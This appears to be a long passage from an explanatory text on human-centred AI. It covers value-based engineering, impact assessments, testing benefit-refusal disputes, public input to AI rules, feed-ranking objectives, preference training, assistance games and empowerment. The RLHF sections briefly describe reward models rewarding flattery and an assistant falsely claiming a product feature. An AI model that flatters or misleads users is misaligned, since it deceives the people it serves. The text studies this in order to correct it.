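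These questions produce long lists. In three case studies, stakeholders named an average of 16 to 19 values each, and students who analysed a Viennese telemedicine start-up found 54 possible harms to values and 63 benefits. The team therefore groups the answers under a few *core values*, each with *value qualities* that make it concrete. It also draws on law and philosophy to fill gaps, since people who say they care about privacy seldom list everything that data protection law covers.

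Spiekermann and Winkler warn against starting from a standard list of principles. Students in Vienna analysed a system for tracking elderly customers inside a fashion shop. Those who had read such a list named privacy as the main ethical issue. Others, who had no list but visited the shop and talked to customers, named helpfulness, because customers would share their location to get an assistant quickly. Since only one group had the list and only the other visited the shop, the comparison can't separate the effect of the list from that of the visit.

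Company leaders and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values. They consider whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether the organisation treats people merely as a means, and whether leaders can personally accept responsibility for the ranking. The other four criteria are the organisation's own ethical principles, its business mission, the environment and existing ethical guidelines. In the fashion shop, privacy could move back above helpfulness at this stage because the law protects it. The ranking does not specify how much of one value the organisation would give up for another.

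For each value quality, the team writes an *ethical value requirement*, asks what could prevent the system from meeting it, and designs a *control* against each threat. The claimant's need belongs under the core value of fairness, and its value quality is the ability to contest a decision. One threat is that a caseworker just confirms the computer's answer. As a control, the office could hide that answer until the caseworker has recorded a judgement. Another is a mistake in the tax records. To counter this, the notice shows claimants the income figure the office used. A numbered *Value Register* links each control to the value it protects, so an auditor can find out years later why the answer is hidden.

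Some controls depend on staff rather than software. If 500 claimants a week dispute a refusal and each case takes 45 minutes, the office needs 375 hours of caseworkers' time a week. With only 300 hours available, the backlog grows by 100 cases a week, and the office will soon miss its ten-day limit however good the notice is. Spiekermann and Winkler make the same point about the fashion shop, where a help button is useless without enough staff to respond.

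The evidence that the method works comes mostly from its developers. They report that it detects ten times more potential harm to values than ordinary development, but this figure counts ideas on paper, and nobody has shown that the resulting systems harm fewer people. The chief technology officer of UNICEF's Yoma platform told them that the method would change how one designs a system by 80 to 85 per cent, and that he would use it again. Managers at a telemedicine company that had already fixed its business purpose were reluctant to change course. In an earlier paper, *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) also acknowledged that it is difficult to measure whether a system is ethical and to take responsibility for a web of connected services. For example, a benefits office that uses the tax authority's records may be unable to correct errors in them.

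### People who never use the system

ISO 9241-210 already tells designers to identify people whom a system affects indirectly, but notes that in practice many people treat "human-centred" and "user-centred" as synonyms. ISO/IEC 42005, published as *Information technology* (2025), formally includes indirectly affected people in its guidance on *impact assessments*, which are documented studies of how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and societies. Its final draft defines an interested party as anyone who can affect a decision, be affected by it or believe themselves to be affected. The assessment has separate parts for directly affected and other parties, for benefits and harms, and for failures and foreseeable misuse.

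For the benefits office, the list would include claimants' children, who may have to change schools after an eviction, and charity advisers, whose queues grow with every batch of refusals. It would also include eligible people who never apply because a neighbour was wrongly refused. They don't appear in usability tests or dispute records. Considering them could add two requirements: an adviser or relative can file a dispute on someone's behalf, and the office publishes how often it overturns refusals.

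The assessment also has to stay up to date. The draft lists changes that should make an organisation consider a new assessment, including changes to the intended use, the data, the system's performance, the law and the places where it operates. If the office's fraud team wanted to use the eligibility scores to choose whom to investigate, the office should reassess first, because the refusal notice helps claimants who lose a payment by mistake but not those who face an investigation.

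ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, and the law firm CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025* notes that it does not require certification, though some laws separately require impact assessments. CMS says a good assessment includes consulting people who are directly or indirectly affected, including vulnerable groups. Yet the draft's examples of possible contributors are research, marketing, security and legal staff, along with labour representatives, and everyone else falls under "other relevant interested parties". An office could therefore write carefully about claimants' children without speaking to any families.

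### Testing whether wrong refusals get corrected

ISO defines *verification* as evidence that a system meets its specified requirements, and *validation* as evidence that it does its intended job in its intended setting. Checking that every refusal notice lists the deciding facts is verification, but to validate the design, the office has to find out whether people it wrongly refused get their money.

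Before launch, the team could give 200 volunteers staged refusals with a planted error, so that it knows the right answer in every case. Suppose the system passes if at least 90 per cent of volunteers file a dispute unaided within 15 minutes. If 20 of the volunteers have difficulty reading and only ten of them succeed, the system still passes if 170 of the other 180 succeed. The team should therefore apply the 90 per cent threshold to each group separately, and recruit more than 20 people from any group that is likely to struggle.

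Caseworkers then receive these disputes mixed with others in which the refusal was correct. They must overturn at least 95 per cent of the wrong refusals and at most 5 per cent of the correct ones. If $c$ is the share of wrongly refused people who file a dispute and $o$ is the share of those disputes that succeed, then

$$\text{share of wrong refusals corrected}=c\times o.$$

At the limits of the test, the share of wrong refusals corrected is $0.90\times0.95=0.855$. After launch, people are ill, frightened or busy, and perhaps only 30 per cent of them dispute a wrong refusal. The share corrected then falls to $0.30\times0.95=0.285$. Out of 1,000 wrong refusals, 715 stand, even though the office can truthfully report that 95 per cent of justified disputes succeed.

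A monitoring rule therefore has to cover people who do not dispute decisions. Each month, caseworkers could decide again 400 randomly chosen refusals that nobody disputed. If the office accepts an error rate of 2 per cent, or eight errors in an average sample, it could suspend automatic refusals whenever the caseworkers find 14 or more. With a true error rate of 2 per cent, this rule would trigger a suspension by chance in about one month out of thirty. At 5 per cent, it would do so in more than nine months out of ten. With a lower threshold, the office would detect problems sooner but suspend a sound system more often, which would delay decisions for other applicants.

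### From consultation to a binding say

The standards leave the choice of the 2 per cent mostly to the organisation. Under ISO 9241-210, users count as actively involved if they help to design a system, supply data or evaluate proposed solutions. A claimant who spends an hour testing the refusal notice therefore counts as actively involved, even with no say over whether the office should refuse people automatically. Under IEEE 7000, stakeholder representatives help to rank values, but the organisation decides whether to invest in the system.

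In 1969, the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein described degrees of public participation as a ladder with eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Consultation is on the fourth rung. Arnstein regarded consultation alone as a sham, because people have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. On higher rungs, claimants could draft the notice with the designers, sit on the board that approves the launch, or hold a veto over it.

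The case for giving a panel of claimants a veto is that the office saves money on every wrong refusal that nobody disputes, so it has a reason to tolerate errors that harm claimants. But claimants also have their own interests, and the panel would answer to nobody, unlike a minister, whom voters can remove. A veto limited to whether the dispute process works would protect claimants from the office's incentive without letting the panel change who is entitled to the benefit.

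### What happened when developers and regulators asked the public

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried to give the public a say in how a chatbot behaves. A roughly representative sample of about 1,000 American adults used the online deliberation platform Polis to vote on proposed rules or add their own (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The resulting list of principles, or "constitution", then guided the training of a language model. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) found in *Collective Constitutional AI* that this model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and performed equally well on other tasks.

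The participants supplied the statements, but Anthropic controlled how they were selected and worded. Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups, and Anthropic kept the statements that reached a consensus threshold in both. It also removed entries it considered invalid and reworded the rest, because people had written statements like "The AI should not do X" while its training method needed instructions to choose one response over another. The consensus rule stops a large group from outvoting a small one. If one group has 700 members and the other 300, a statement supported by 90 per cent of the first and 40 per cent of the second has 75 per cent support overall but would fail a threshold of 50 per cent in each group. The rule also favours statements to which few people object. A need that matters greatly to a few people, such as claimants who depend on a benefit, may never come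 up in a sample of the whole population.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) presents a more recent method, which draws principles from people's stated reasons and values as well as their choices between responses. Survey participants overwhelmingly preferred the resulting constitution to one from an earlier method. This is evidence that people recognise their views in the document, though it is easier to approve a list of rules than to live with a system that applies them.

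In another recent exercise, on British health regulation, the path from the public to a decision was clearer. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up an independent commission on regulating AI in health care, and in June MHRA (2026) published what it had learned from patients, the public, health professionals and industry. The commission's research partner was the Health Foundation, a charity. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* describes the workshops Ipsos ran for the charity in March and April 2026 with 78 people in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff.

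Participants put accuracy first. They generally expected an AI tool to perform at least as well, under real working conditions, as a clinician in the same field who has enough time. This is close to a testable requirement because it specifies the comparison group for a trial and excludes rushed doctors from it. Participants also wanted human oversight, stricter rules for riskier uses, and continuous monitoring by regulators who can intervene. They valued faster treatment, but only once accuracy and oversight were assured. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) combines the workshops with polling and concludes that public support for AI in health care is conditional on such safeguards.

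Seventy-eight people are too few for reliable percentages, but discussion can reveal reasons that a poll would miss. The results also depend on who takes part. In the Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026), a survey of 8,000 members of the public and 2,000 health service staff, staff were more likely than the public to support using AI in patient care. A hospital that consulted only its staff would overestimate its patients' support.

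The participants informed a commission whose recommendations inform the regulator, so they were still two steps from a decision. The commission published its report on 10 September 2026, and ai@cam (2026), an AI programme at the University of Cambridge, welcomed its view that good regulation helps innovation that people want and trust. Such general agreement does not show that the public changed anything. A regulator could provide better evidence by publishing a version of the Value Register that lists each public demand with the rule that meets it or the reason it was rejected.

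People can also say clearly what they want and see little result. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports a survey of 1,928 British adults in late 2025, in which 89 per cent put safety before speed when faced with a trade-off. It describes a severe misalignment with the government's priorities. A government may have good reasons to differ from a poll, especially since respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a statement about safety. But if it has already decided, another consultation wastes the participants' time and makes the decision seem more legitimate than it is.

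### Norman's objections to designing for individuals

Donald Norman, whose work in the 1980s helped to establish human-centred design, criticised it in his 2005 essay *Human-Centered Design Considered Harmful*. He argued that a design that suits particular individuals can be worse for others, and that a team that grants every request ends up with a complicated, incoherent product. Norman proposed studying the activity instead of the person, and thought a strong designer should sometimes overrule users. His evidence was examples such as cars and hand tools that work well without formal user studies, but these leave out the products that failed because nobody studied their users.

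The criticism applies to the benefits office. Refused claimants ask for an easier way to dispute a decision, and a team that listens only to them will keep improving the notice. But the activity to design for is getting the right payment on time. A designer who studied it might find that half the wrong refusals come from out-of-date tax records, and that asking applicants to confirm their income before any decision would prevent thousands of disputes. The office would still need a dispute process, because some errors will remain and the designer may be wrong about the cause.

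In *Design for a Better World* (2023), Norman widened his focus to *humanity-centred* design, which considers all people, other living things and the environment over the long term. He wanted communities to lead this work where possible, which fits uneasily with the strong designer he favoured in 2005. Humanity-centred design is also harder to test, since a team can recruit claimants for a trial but not future generations. Somebody has to set limits on their behalf, such as a cap on the energy a system may use.

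### A model with no fixed context

The first step of the cycle is to specify the users and their task. The benefits office knows both, but the developer of a general-purpose model knows neither in advance. For generic products with dispersed users, ISO recommends choosing groups with particular characteristics and involving their representatives. This works for a camera but is much harder for a chatbot that helps one person with a tax form and another with a bereavement. The chatbot's makers may also discover a major use, such as deeply personal advice, only after it has become common. Xu adds that an AI system's behaviour can change and that its output is uncertain, so a design that passed its tests may not stay the same.

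Part of the answer is to divide the work between the developer and the organisation using the system. If the benefits office builds its system on a general-purpose model, the office can specify the context and run the tests with claimants, while the developer tells it what the model can do and when it changes. The list of changes in ISO/IEC 42005 then becomes hard to follow in practice, because an update to the model could require a new assessment by every organisation that uses it. The draft allows a brief assessment first, to decide whether a full one is necessary. For the office, that could mean repeating the planted-error test with each new version before it refuses any claimant.

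When a claimant at home asks a chatbot whether to dispute a benefits refusal, no benefits office is involved. The developer can study samples of real conversations, with privacy protections, to find uses that are common or have serious consequences, and then work through the design cycle for those uses. Benefits advice might be one of them, and the chatbot could be required to mention the deadline for a dispute and suggest a free adviser. Sampling will miss rare uses, and the people they harm may not know that a chatbot's advice was the cause.

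## Training and ranking objectives that aim at people's interests

A requirement that a chatbot mention the deadline for a benefits dispute covers only one kind of conversation. Most of what a chatbot or a social media feed does depends on its objective function, which developers optimise over millions of cases that no requirement covers. A *human-centred objective* is an objective function or acceptance test defined by effects on people instead of task scores or usage.

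### Adding a judgement to the feed formula

For each post a user might see, a feed-ranking system predicts how likely the user is to take various actions, then adds up the predictions:

$$\text{score}=\sum_k w_k\,P(\text{action}_k).$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight the platform gives to action $k$. X's published description of its "For You" feed (X, 2026) lists fifteen predicted actions, with negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting, but omits the weights' values. Real formulas often have hundreds more terms, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a record of a workshop with specialists from seven large platforms.

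Suppose a platform ranks posts by predicting whether a user will comment on or like them, with a weight of 15 for a comment and 1 for a like. Post A makes a provocative claim about a local school, and post B explains how to apply for a place there. The platform then adds a third prediction, the chance that the user will later call the post worthwhile, with a weight of 4.

| | P(comment) | P(like) | P(worthwhile) | Original score | New score |
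|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.2 | **1.55** | 2.35 |
| Post B | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.50 | **3.30** |

Post B ranks first whenever the new term's weight is above 2.1. The optimiser is unchanged, but one of its targets now comes from asking users rather than observing their behaviour.

Platforms can't ask about every post, so they survey a small random sample and train a model to predict everyone else's answers. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with the real answers. If such a model is well calibrated and the answers split roughly evenly, most of its predictions lie within about ten percentage points of the average, so it will rarely put two posts as far apart as 0.2 and 0.7. With more typical predictions of 0.4 for post A and 0.5 for post B, A again scores higher, by 3.15 to 2.50. To rank B first, the platform would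 need to give the predictions a weight above 10.5, which would also magnify the model's mistakes. People may also answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world, and on five-point scales they seldom choose anything below 4.

Even weak predictions seem useful. Five of the seven platforms already used them. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question cut views of misinformation by 12 per cent.

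Some changes of this kind reduce a platform's usage at first and increase it later. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some measures of quality from the ranking for a random group of users, who were more active after one month and less active after two years. Platforms usually test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, which is too short to detect such reversals.

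### Facebook's attempt to reward meaningful interaction

An objective that still counts engagement is not human-centred, even if it is meant to serve users. In January 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed to promote "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the aim was to improve users' well-being, and expected people to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported from internal documents that the company measured success with a points system in which a like was worth one point, a reaction or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment thirty.

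Posts that started arguments collected plenty of comments. Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage because it reached more people. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50 to 80 per cent, though a Facebook spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions in society had been growing for decades. Still, an experiment that changes the feed for a random group of users would miss this effect, because parties write for their whole audience, not just the people in the experimental group.

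Facebook's staff proposed removing the boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. The company did so for civic and health information in 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg's position was that the company would not launch the change more widely if there was a "material tradeoff" with the interaction measure. The points used in that measure had begun as a stand-in for well-being but had become a target in themselves.

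### Experiments with re-ranked feeds

Outside researchers no longer need a platform's permission to test a different ranking, because a browser extension can intercept a volunteer's feed and reorder it before it appears. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. Their paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, appeared in Science in 2025.

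Piccardi's team took its objective from political science. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) had already turned survey measures of anti-democratic attitudes into something a ranking system could score. Piccardi's team used eight of these attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. A language model flagged every political post that expressed at least four of them, and the extension moved those posts down the feed.

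The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reports that after a week of seeing 91 per cent fewer flagged posts than a control group, people rated the opposing party 2.11 points warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In a parallel experiment that added hostile posts, warmth fell by 2.48 points. People also felt less angry and sad while scrolling the feed with fewer flagged posts, though not in the survey afterwards. Time spent on X and the number of likes and reposts did not change significantly. The two experiments found similar effects in opposite directions, which makes a chance result less likely, but the interval for the feed with fewer flagged posts nearly reaches zero and a week is a short trial.

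Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer and larger test. They invited researchers to submit ranking methods, chose three, added two of their own, and tested the five methods on the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 Americans over six months. They measured polarisation by how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than the other, and by how comfortable they were with having friends from each.

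| Ranking | What it changed | Polarisation (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up compassionate, curious or reasoned posts | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Added posts that break political stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Added posts that both parties' supporters should value | Not significant |
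| Add News | Added news from 95 credible, politically varied sources | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, and the gap in warmth between the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues estimate that this is about as large as two and a half years of change in the long-run American trend. Daily time spent fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit. It rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so even if X ranks posts to maximise time, its existing ranking did not reach the maximum.

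Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 SD, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge organisers' summary, suggests that this may be because they did not repeatedly test the rankings with users. Well-being, news knowledge and support for partisan violence did not change detectably. The polarisation result is the least secure of the main findings, because it only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance and the researchers examined ten outcomes. The experiment may also have underestimated what a platform could achieve, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and could not affect what other people posted.

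### Approval from both sides

Diverse Approval is an example of *bridging*, which favours content that opposed groups both approve of. Suppose 90 per cent of one party's supporters and 10 per cent of the other's would approve of post C, while 45 per cent of each would approve of post D. Post C has the higher average, 50 per cent to 45. A simple bridging score multiplies the two rates, which ranks D higher, at about 0.20 to C's 0.09.

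X uses a more elaborate version for Community Notes, the corrections that users write for misleading posts. Wojcik and colleagues described the method in *Birdwatch* (2022). It models the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n,$$

where $\mu$ is the average rating, $i_u$ is how generous the user tends to be, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the user and the note on the main line of disagreement. If a note is popular only with people who share its viewpoint, the last term accounts for the popularity. What remains, $i_n$, is the helpfulness that viewpoint does not explain, and X shows notes for which it is high. Cunningham and colleagues cite Twitter's finding that people rated such notes as more helpful, and that the notes were better at correcting false information.

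The evidence for bridging in whole feeds is weaker. Diverse Approval had no significant effect on polarisation by itself, and was the only one of the five rankings that reduced time on X. It used a language model to predict what average Republicans and Democrats would value, whereas Community Notes uses ratings from people on both sides. A platform that used bridging alone would also rank an accurate report low if it embarrassed one party and so got little approval from that party's supporters.

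William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues tried a related approach on Bluesky in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026). For eight weeks, 2,000 American partisans each saw a feed that either ranked posts by engagement, showed the newest posts first, or gave less weight to politically extreme users. After the election, the engagement feed contained 57.3 per cent more political posts than the newest-first feed, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*. Giving less weight to extreme users reduced toxic and political content without making people's overall experience worse, Northwestern University (2026) reports. The newest-first feed also gave people a good experience with less contentious content, so a platform would need another reason to prefer the new method. One reason is that people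 spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram when they were moved to roughly chronological feeds in 2020.

### Training language models on preferences

A chatbot composes its answers instead of choosing among existing posts, so its developers need an objective that can score any text. The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which one they prefer. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to question $x$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

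$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

The developers then adjust the language model, written $\pi$, to earn a high reward without drifting far from the original model $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The second term is a penalty that grows as the new model's probabilities for different answers move away from the old model's, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The penalty matters because the reward model is a proxy and becomes unreliable on text unlike anything the raters saw.

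Suppose the original model flatters the user in 20 per cent of its answers and is candid in the rest, and the reward model mistakenly gives flattery a reward of 2 and candour a reward of 1. The best solution multiplies each original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Flattery then rises to 40 per cent of answers with $\beta=1$ and to 93 per cent with $\beta=0.25$. A strong penalty limits both the damage from a wrong reward and the benefit from a correct one.

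*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. By that measure, the better objective more than made up for the model being over 100 times smaller. Training with human feedback also uses people's judgements directly, which next-word prediction does not. But raters judge an answer soon after reading it, when they seldom know whether its advice will work. Their quick approval can reward flattery, and OpenAI's GPT-4o update is an example.

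Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, argue that human aims belong at every stage of development, starting with the choice of data, not only in this last stage of training. They also point out that raters often have little say over which values their ratings favour, because managers and clients write the instructions.

### What happens when raters disagree

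In Ouyang's study, raters agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time. A reward model gives each answer one number, so it has to combine their views somehow. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out how in *Distributional Preference Learning*. When raters differ in ways the data do not record, and the comparisons cover all pairs of answers evenly, the trained reward ranks answers by their *Borda count*. For a set of answers $\mathcal{A}$, this is

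$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}P(a\succ b),$$

the average chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers $a$ to another answer.

Suppose a user asks whether to dispute a benefits refusal. Answer A advises the user to dispute it, answer B sets out the arguments on both sides, and answer C declines to help. If 55 per cent of raters rank the answers ABC and 45 per cent rank them BCA, a majority prefers A to B. But the reward model puts B first, because B wins a larger share of its comparisons. B wins 45 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, an average of 72.5 per cent, while A wins 55 per cent against each of the others. If the developer had left out C, the model would have put A first.

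This breaks the last of Arrow's conditions, that the ranking of A against B depends only on how people rank those two. Answer B may well be a sensible compromise, but the developer never chose this voting rule and may not realise that the winner depends partly on which answers are compared. Like the rankings in Arrow's theorem, the data also omit how much each rater cares.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range indicates that raters may disagree, so a developer can avoid answers that some of them would rate very badly. The developer must still decide whose view should prevail.

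### Rewards for whole conversations and later outcomes

A model that earns its reward one answer at a time has little reason to ask a question, since a question leaves the user's request unfinished. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) tackled this in *CollabLLM*. For each possible reply, their method simulates several ways the conversation could continue, with another language model playing the user, and scores the results. In simplified form, the reward for a reply $m$ is

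$$R(m)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{task success}-\text{cost in length}+\text{quality of interaction}\mid m\bigr].$$

A question such as "Who is this letter for?" earns a high reward if it leads to a better letter with fewer corrections, even though it produces no letter immediately. In a study with 201 people, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 per cent. Testing with real people matters because the training relied on simulated users, and simulated patients had proved a poor guide to how people use medical chatbots. The reward covers only the conversation, so it does not reflect whether the letter achieved its purpose.

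*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) went further by showing raters what happened next before they judge an answer. Suppose a shopping assistant pleases a customer by saying that a television has a feature it lacks. A rater may reward that answer after seeing only the conversation, but not after also seeing the customer receive the television. Waiting for real outcomes would take too long in training, so a model simulates plausible ones. Across shopping, restaurant and course advice, this method produced answers that served users better than ordinary preference training did. It is most convincing for such advice, where the outcome arrives soon and is easy to recognise. It is less convincing for advice such as leaving a job, because nobody can simulate with much confidence how the person's life will go afterwards.

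### The OpenAI and MIT trial of chatbot use

Effects on people's lives can also take weeks to appear, and can then be hard to attribute to the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a text, neutral-voice or expressive-voice version of ChatGPT, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

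People who used the chatbot more each day ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with others. The trial cannot establish that heavy use caused this, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot and lonely people may have used it more often. It also had no group without a chatbot. In the randomised comparisons, voice initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal topics slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence.

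A developer could not derive a reward for minimising harm from these results, because even the randomly assigned topic raised one harm and lowered another. The trial does support using a warning signal, such as a rapid rise in one person's daily use, which might prompt the developer to look more closely.

Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to feed ranking typically shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD) over one to six months. A trial needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD. A large platform can recruit that many, but it cannot wait months for the result of every small adjustment. It can use well-being as an occasional check on the whole system, but it still needs faster measures for daily decisions.

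### Machines that are unsure what people want

All these methods have the machine maximise a reward as though it were correct. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a setup, now called an *assistance game*, in which the person and the machine share a reward that only the person knows. The machine starts with a range of possible rewards and narrows it down by observing what the person does.

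One consequence is that the objective itself can favour asking before acting. Let $U$ be the value to the user of some action, such as sending an angry email on their behalf, and $c$ the cost of interrupting them. If the user will approve the action only when it is good for them, asking first is worth

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-c.$$

Suppose the email has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −20. Sending it without asking has an expected value of $7-6=1$. Asking carries a penalty of 1 and has an expected value of $7-1=6$, so the machine asks. If it were 99 per cent sure that the email was welcome, sending would be worth 9.7 and asking 8.9, so it would send the email without asking.

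For a long time, researchers could work out an assistant's best behaviour only in tiny examples. Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) tackled a much larger problem in *AssistanceZero*, where an assistant helps people build houses in the game Minecraft and more than $10^{400}$ goals are possible. People needed significantly fewer actions to finish a building with its help. Building is an unusually favourable case, because each block someone places is good evidence of what they want. Scrolling at two in the morning is harder to interpret, because it could reflect interest or a failure of self-control. If a machine uses the wrong theory of how behaviour reveals goals, more evidence can lead it to assign a higher probability to the wrong goal. An assistance game with many people also raises the earlier problem of how to weigh their goals against each other.

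### Preserving a person's ability to act

Another approach avoids guessing goals by protecting a person's capacity to pursue whatever goals they have. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) defined this capacity as *empowerment*:

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s).$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $A$ is the person's action or sequence of actions, and $S'$ is the situation that results. $I$ is mutual information, which measures in bits how much the choice of action determines the result, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. In a predictable world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations the person can bring about. If a wheelchair user can reach eight rooms, their empowerment is 3 bits. If a cleaning robot leaves a box in the hall and the person can then reach only two rooms, their empowerment drops to 1 bit. A robot that scores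 well by this measure will move the box, and it doesn't need to know which room the person wants.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to programming in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their assistant completes code only as far as it is predictable and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a user study, the 18 participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time, although it made 38 per cent fewer suggestions. The study was small, but it suggests that people do not always want an assistant to do as much as possible.

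Empowerment counts options without regard to their worth. Access to eight cupboards scores higher than access to the kitchen and the bathroom, and a gambler who asks a casino to refuse them entry reduces their own empowerment for good reasons. Increasing one person's options can also reduce another's, as when the robot clears the wheelchair user's hall by blocking a neighbour's door. The measure works best as a safeguard alongside another objective, to stop an assistant from removing choices while it pursues a goal it may have misunderstood.

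### Developers' rules and the objection from paternalism

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, and can use them in training by having a model grade answers against them. An October 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Model Spec* added a section on supporting users' ties to other people and avoiding language that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, reliance on the model is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson unless they have said they want to improve. This standard is sensible, but the model usually has to guess what a person would endorse. Published rules are evidence of what a developer intends, but only tests of the finished model can show whether it complies.

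A critic could call these objectives *paternalism*, meaning interference with people's choices for their own good. After a hard day, a user may want to read celebrity gossip without the platform judging whether it was worthwhile. The objection is weakest against the survey term in the feed formula, because that term uses the user's own later judgement. Even there, the platform favours that judgement over what the user wanted while scrolling, and later regret is not always a better guide than enjoyment at the time.

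Reducing political hostility needs a different defence, since users did not ask for it. The philosopher John Stuart Mill held that society may restrict people's freedom to prevent harm to others but not merely for their own good, and hostility between parties can harm people who never use X. That answers the charge of paternalism but leaves open who may decide which political feelings are harmful. A ranking that demotes outrage will also demote justified outrage, such as anger at a party that wants to take away a minority's rights. In the Piccardi experiment, 74 per cent of participants noticed no effect on their experience. This makes the findings more credible, but it is also worrying, because a government or a platform's owner might use the same method without most users noticing.

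Defenders can answer that every ranking affects people's views. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, and found that switching from chronological to algorithmic shifted political opinions in a conservative direction. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) describes an experiment with about 1,500 people, which found that simple changes to how posts are selected and ranked affect the beliefs participants form. So a platform that ranks by engagement also influences its users, whether or not it means to. This does not make every deliberate influence acceptable. A platform that discloses its aims and lets people refuse them has a better claim to legitimacy than one that does neither.

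Offering users a choice of ranking objectives protects fewer people than it seems to, because on most platforms only a few per cent ever use the ranking controls. An internal Meta document, which Cunningham and colleagues quote from a court case, reported that 0.72 per cent of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35 per cent left the setting on when it was on from the start. Most users will therefore get whatever objective the platform chooses as the default.

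## What human oversight requires and how well it works

Ranking controls protect few people if hardly anyone uses them, so an organisation may instead assign someone to watch the system and step in when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires such *human oversight* for high-risk uses.

A caseworker who reviews automatic benefit refusals needs five things:

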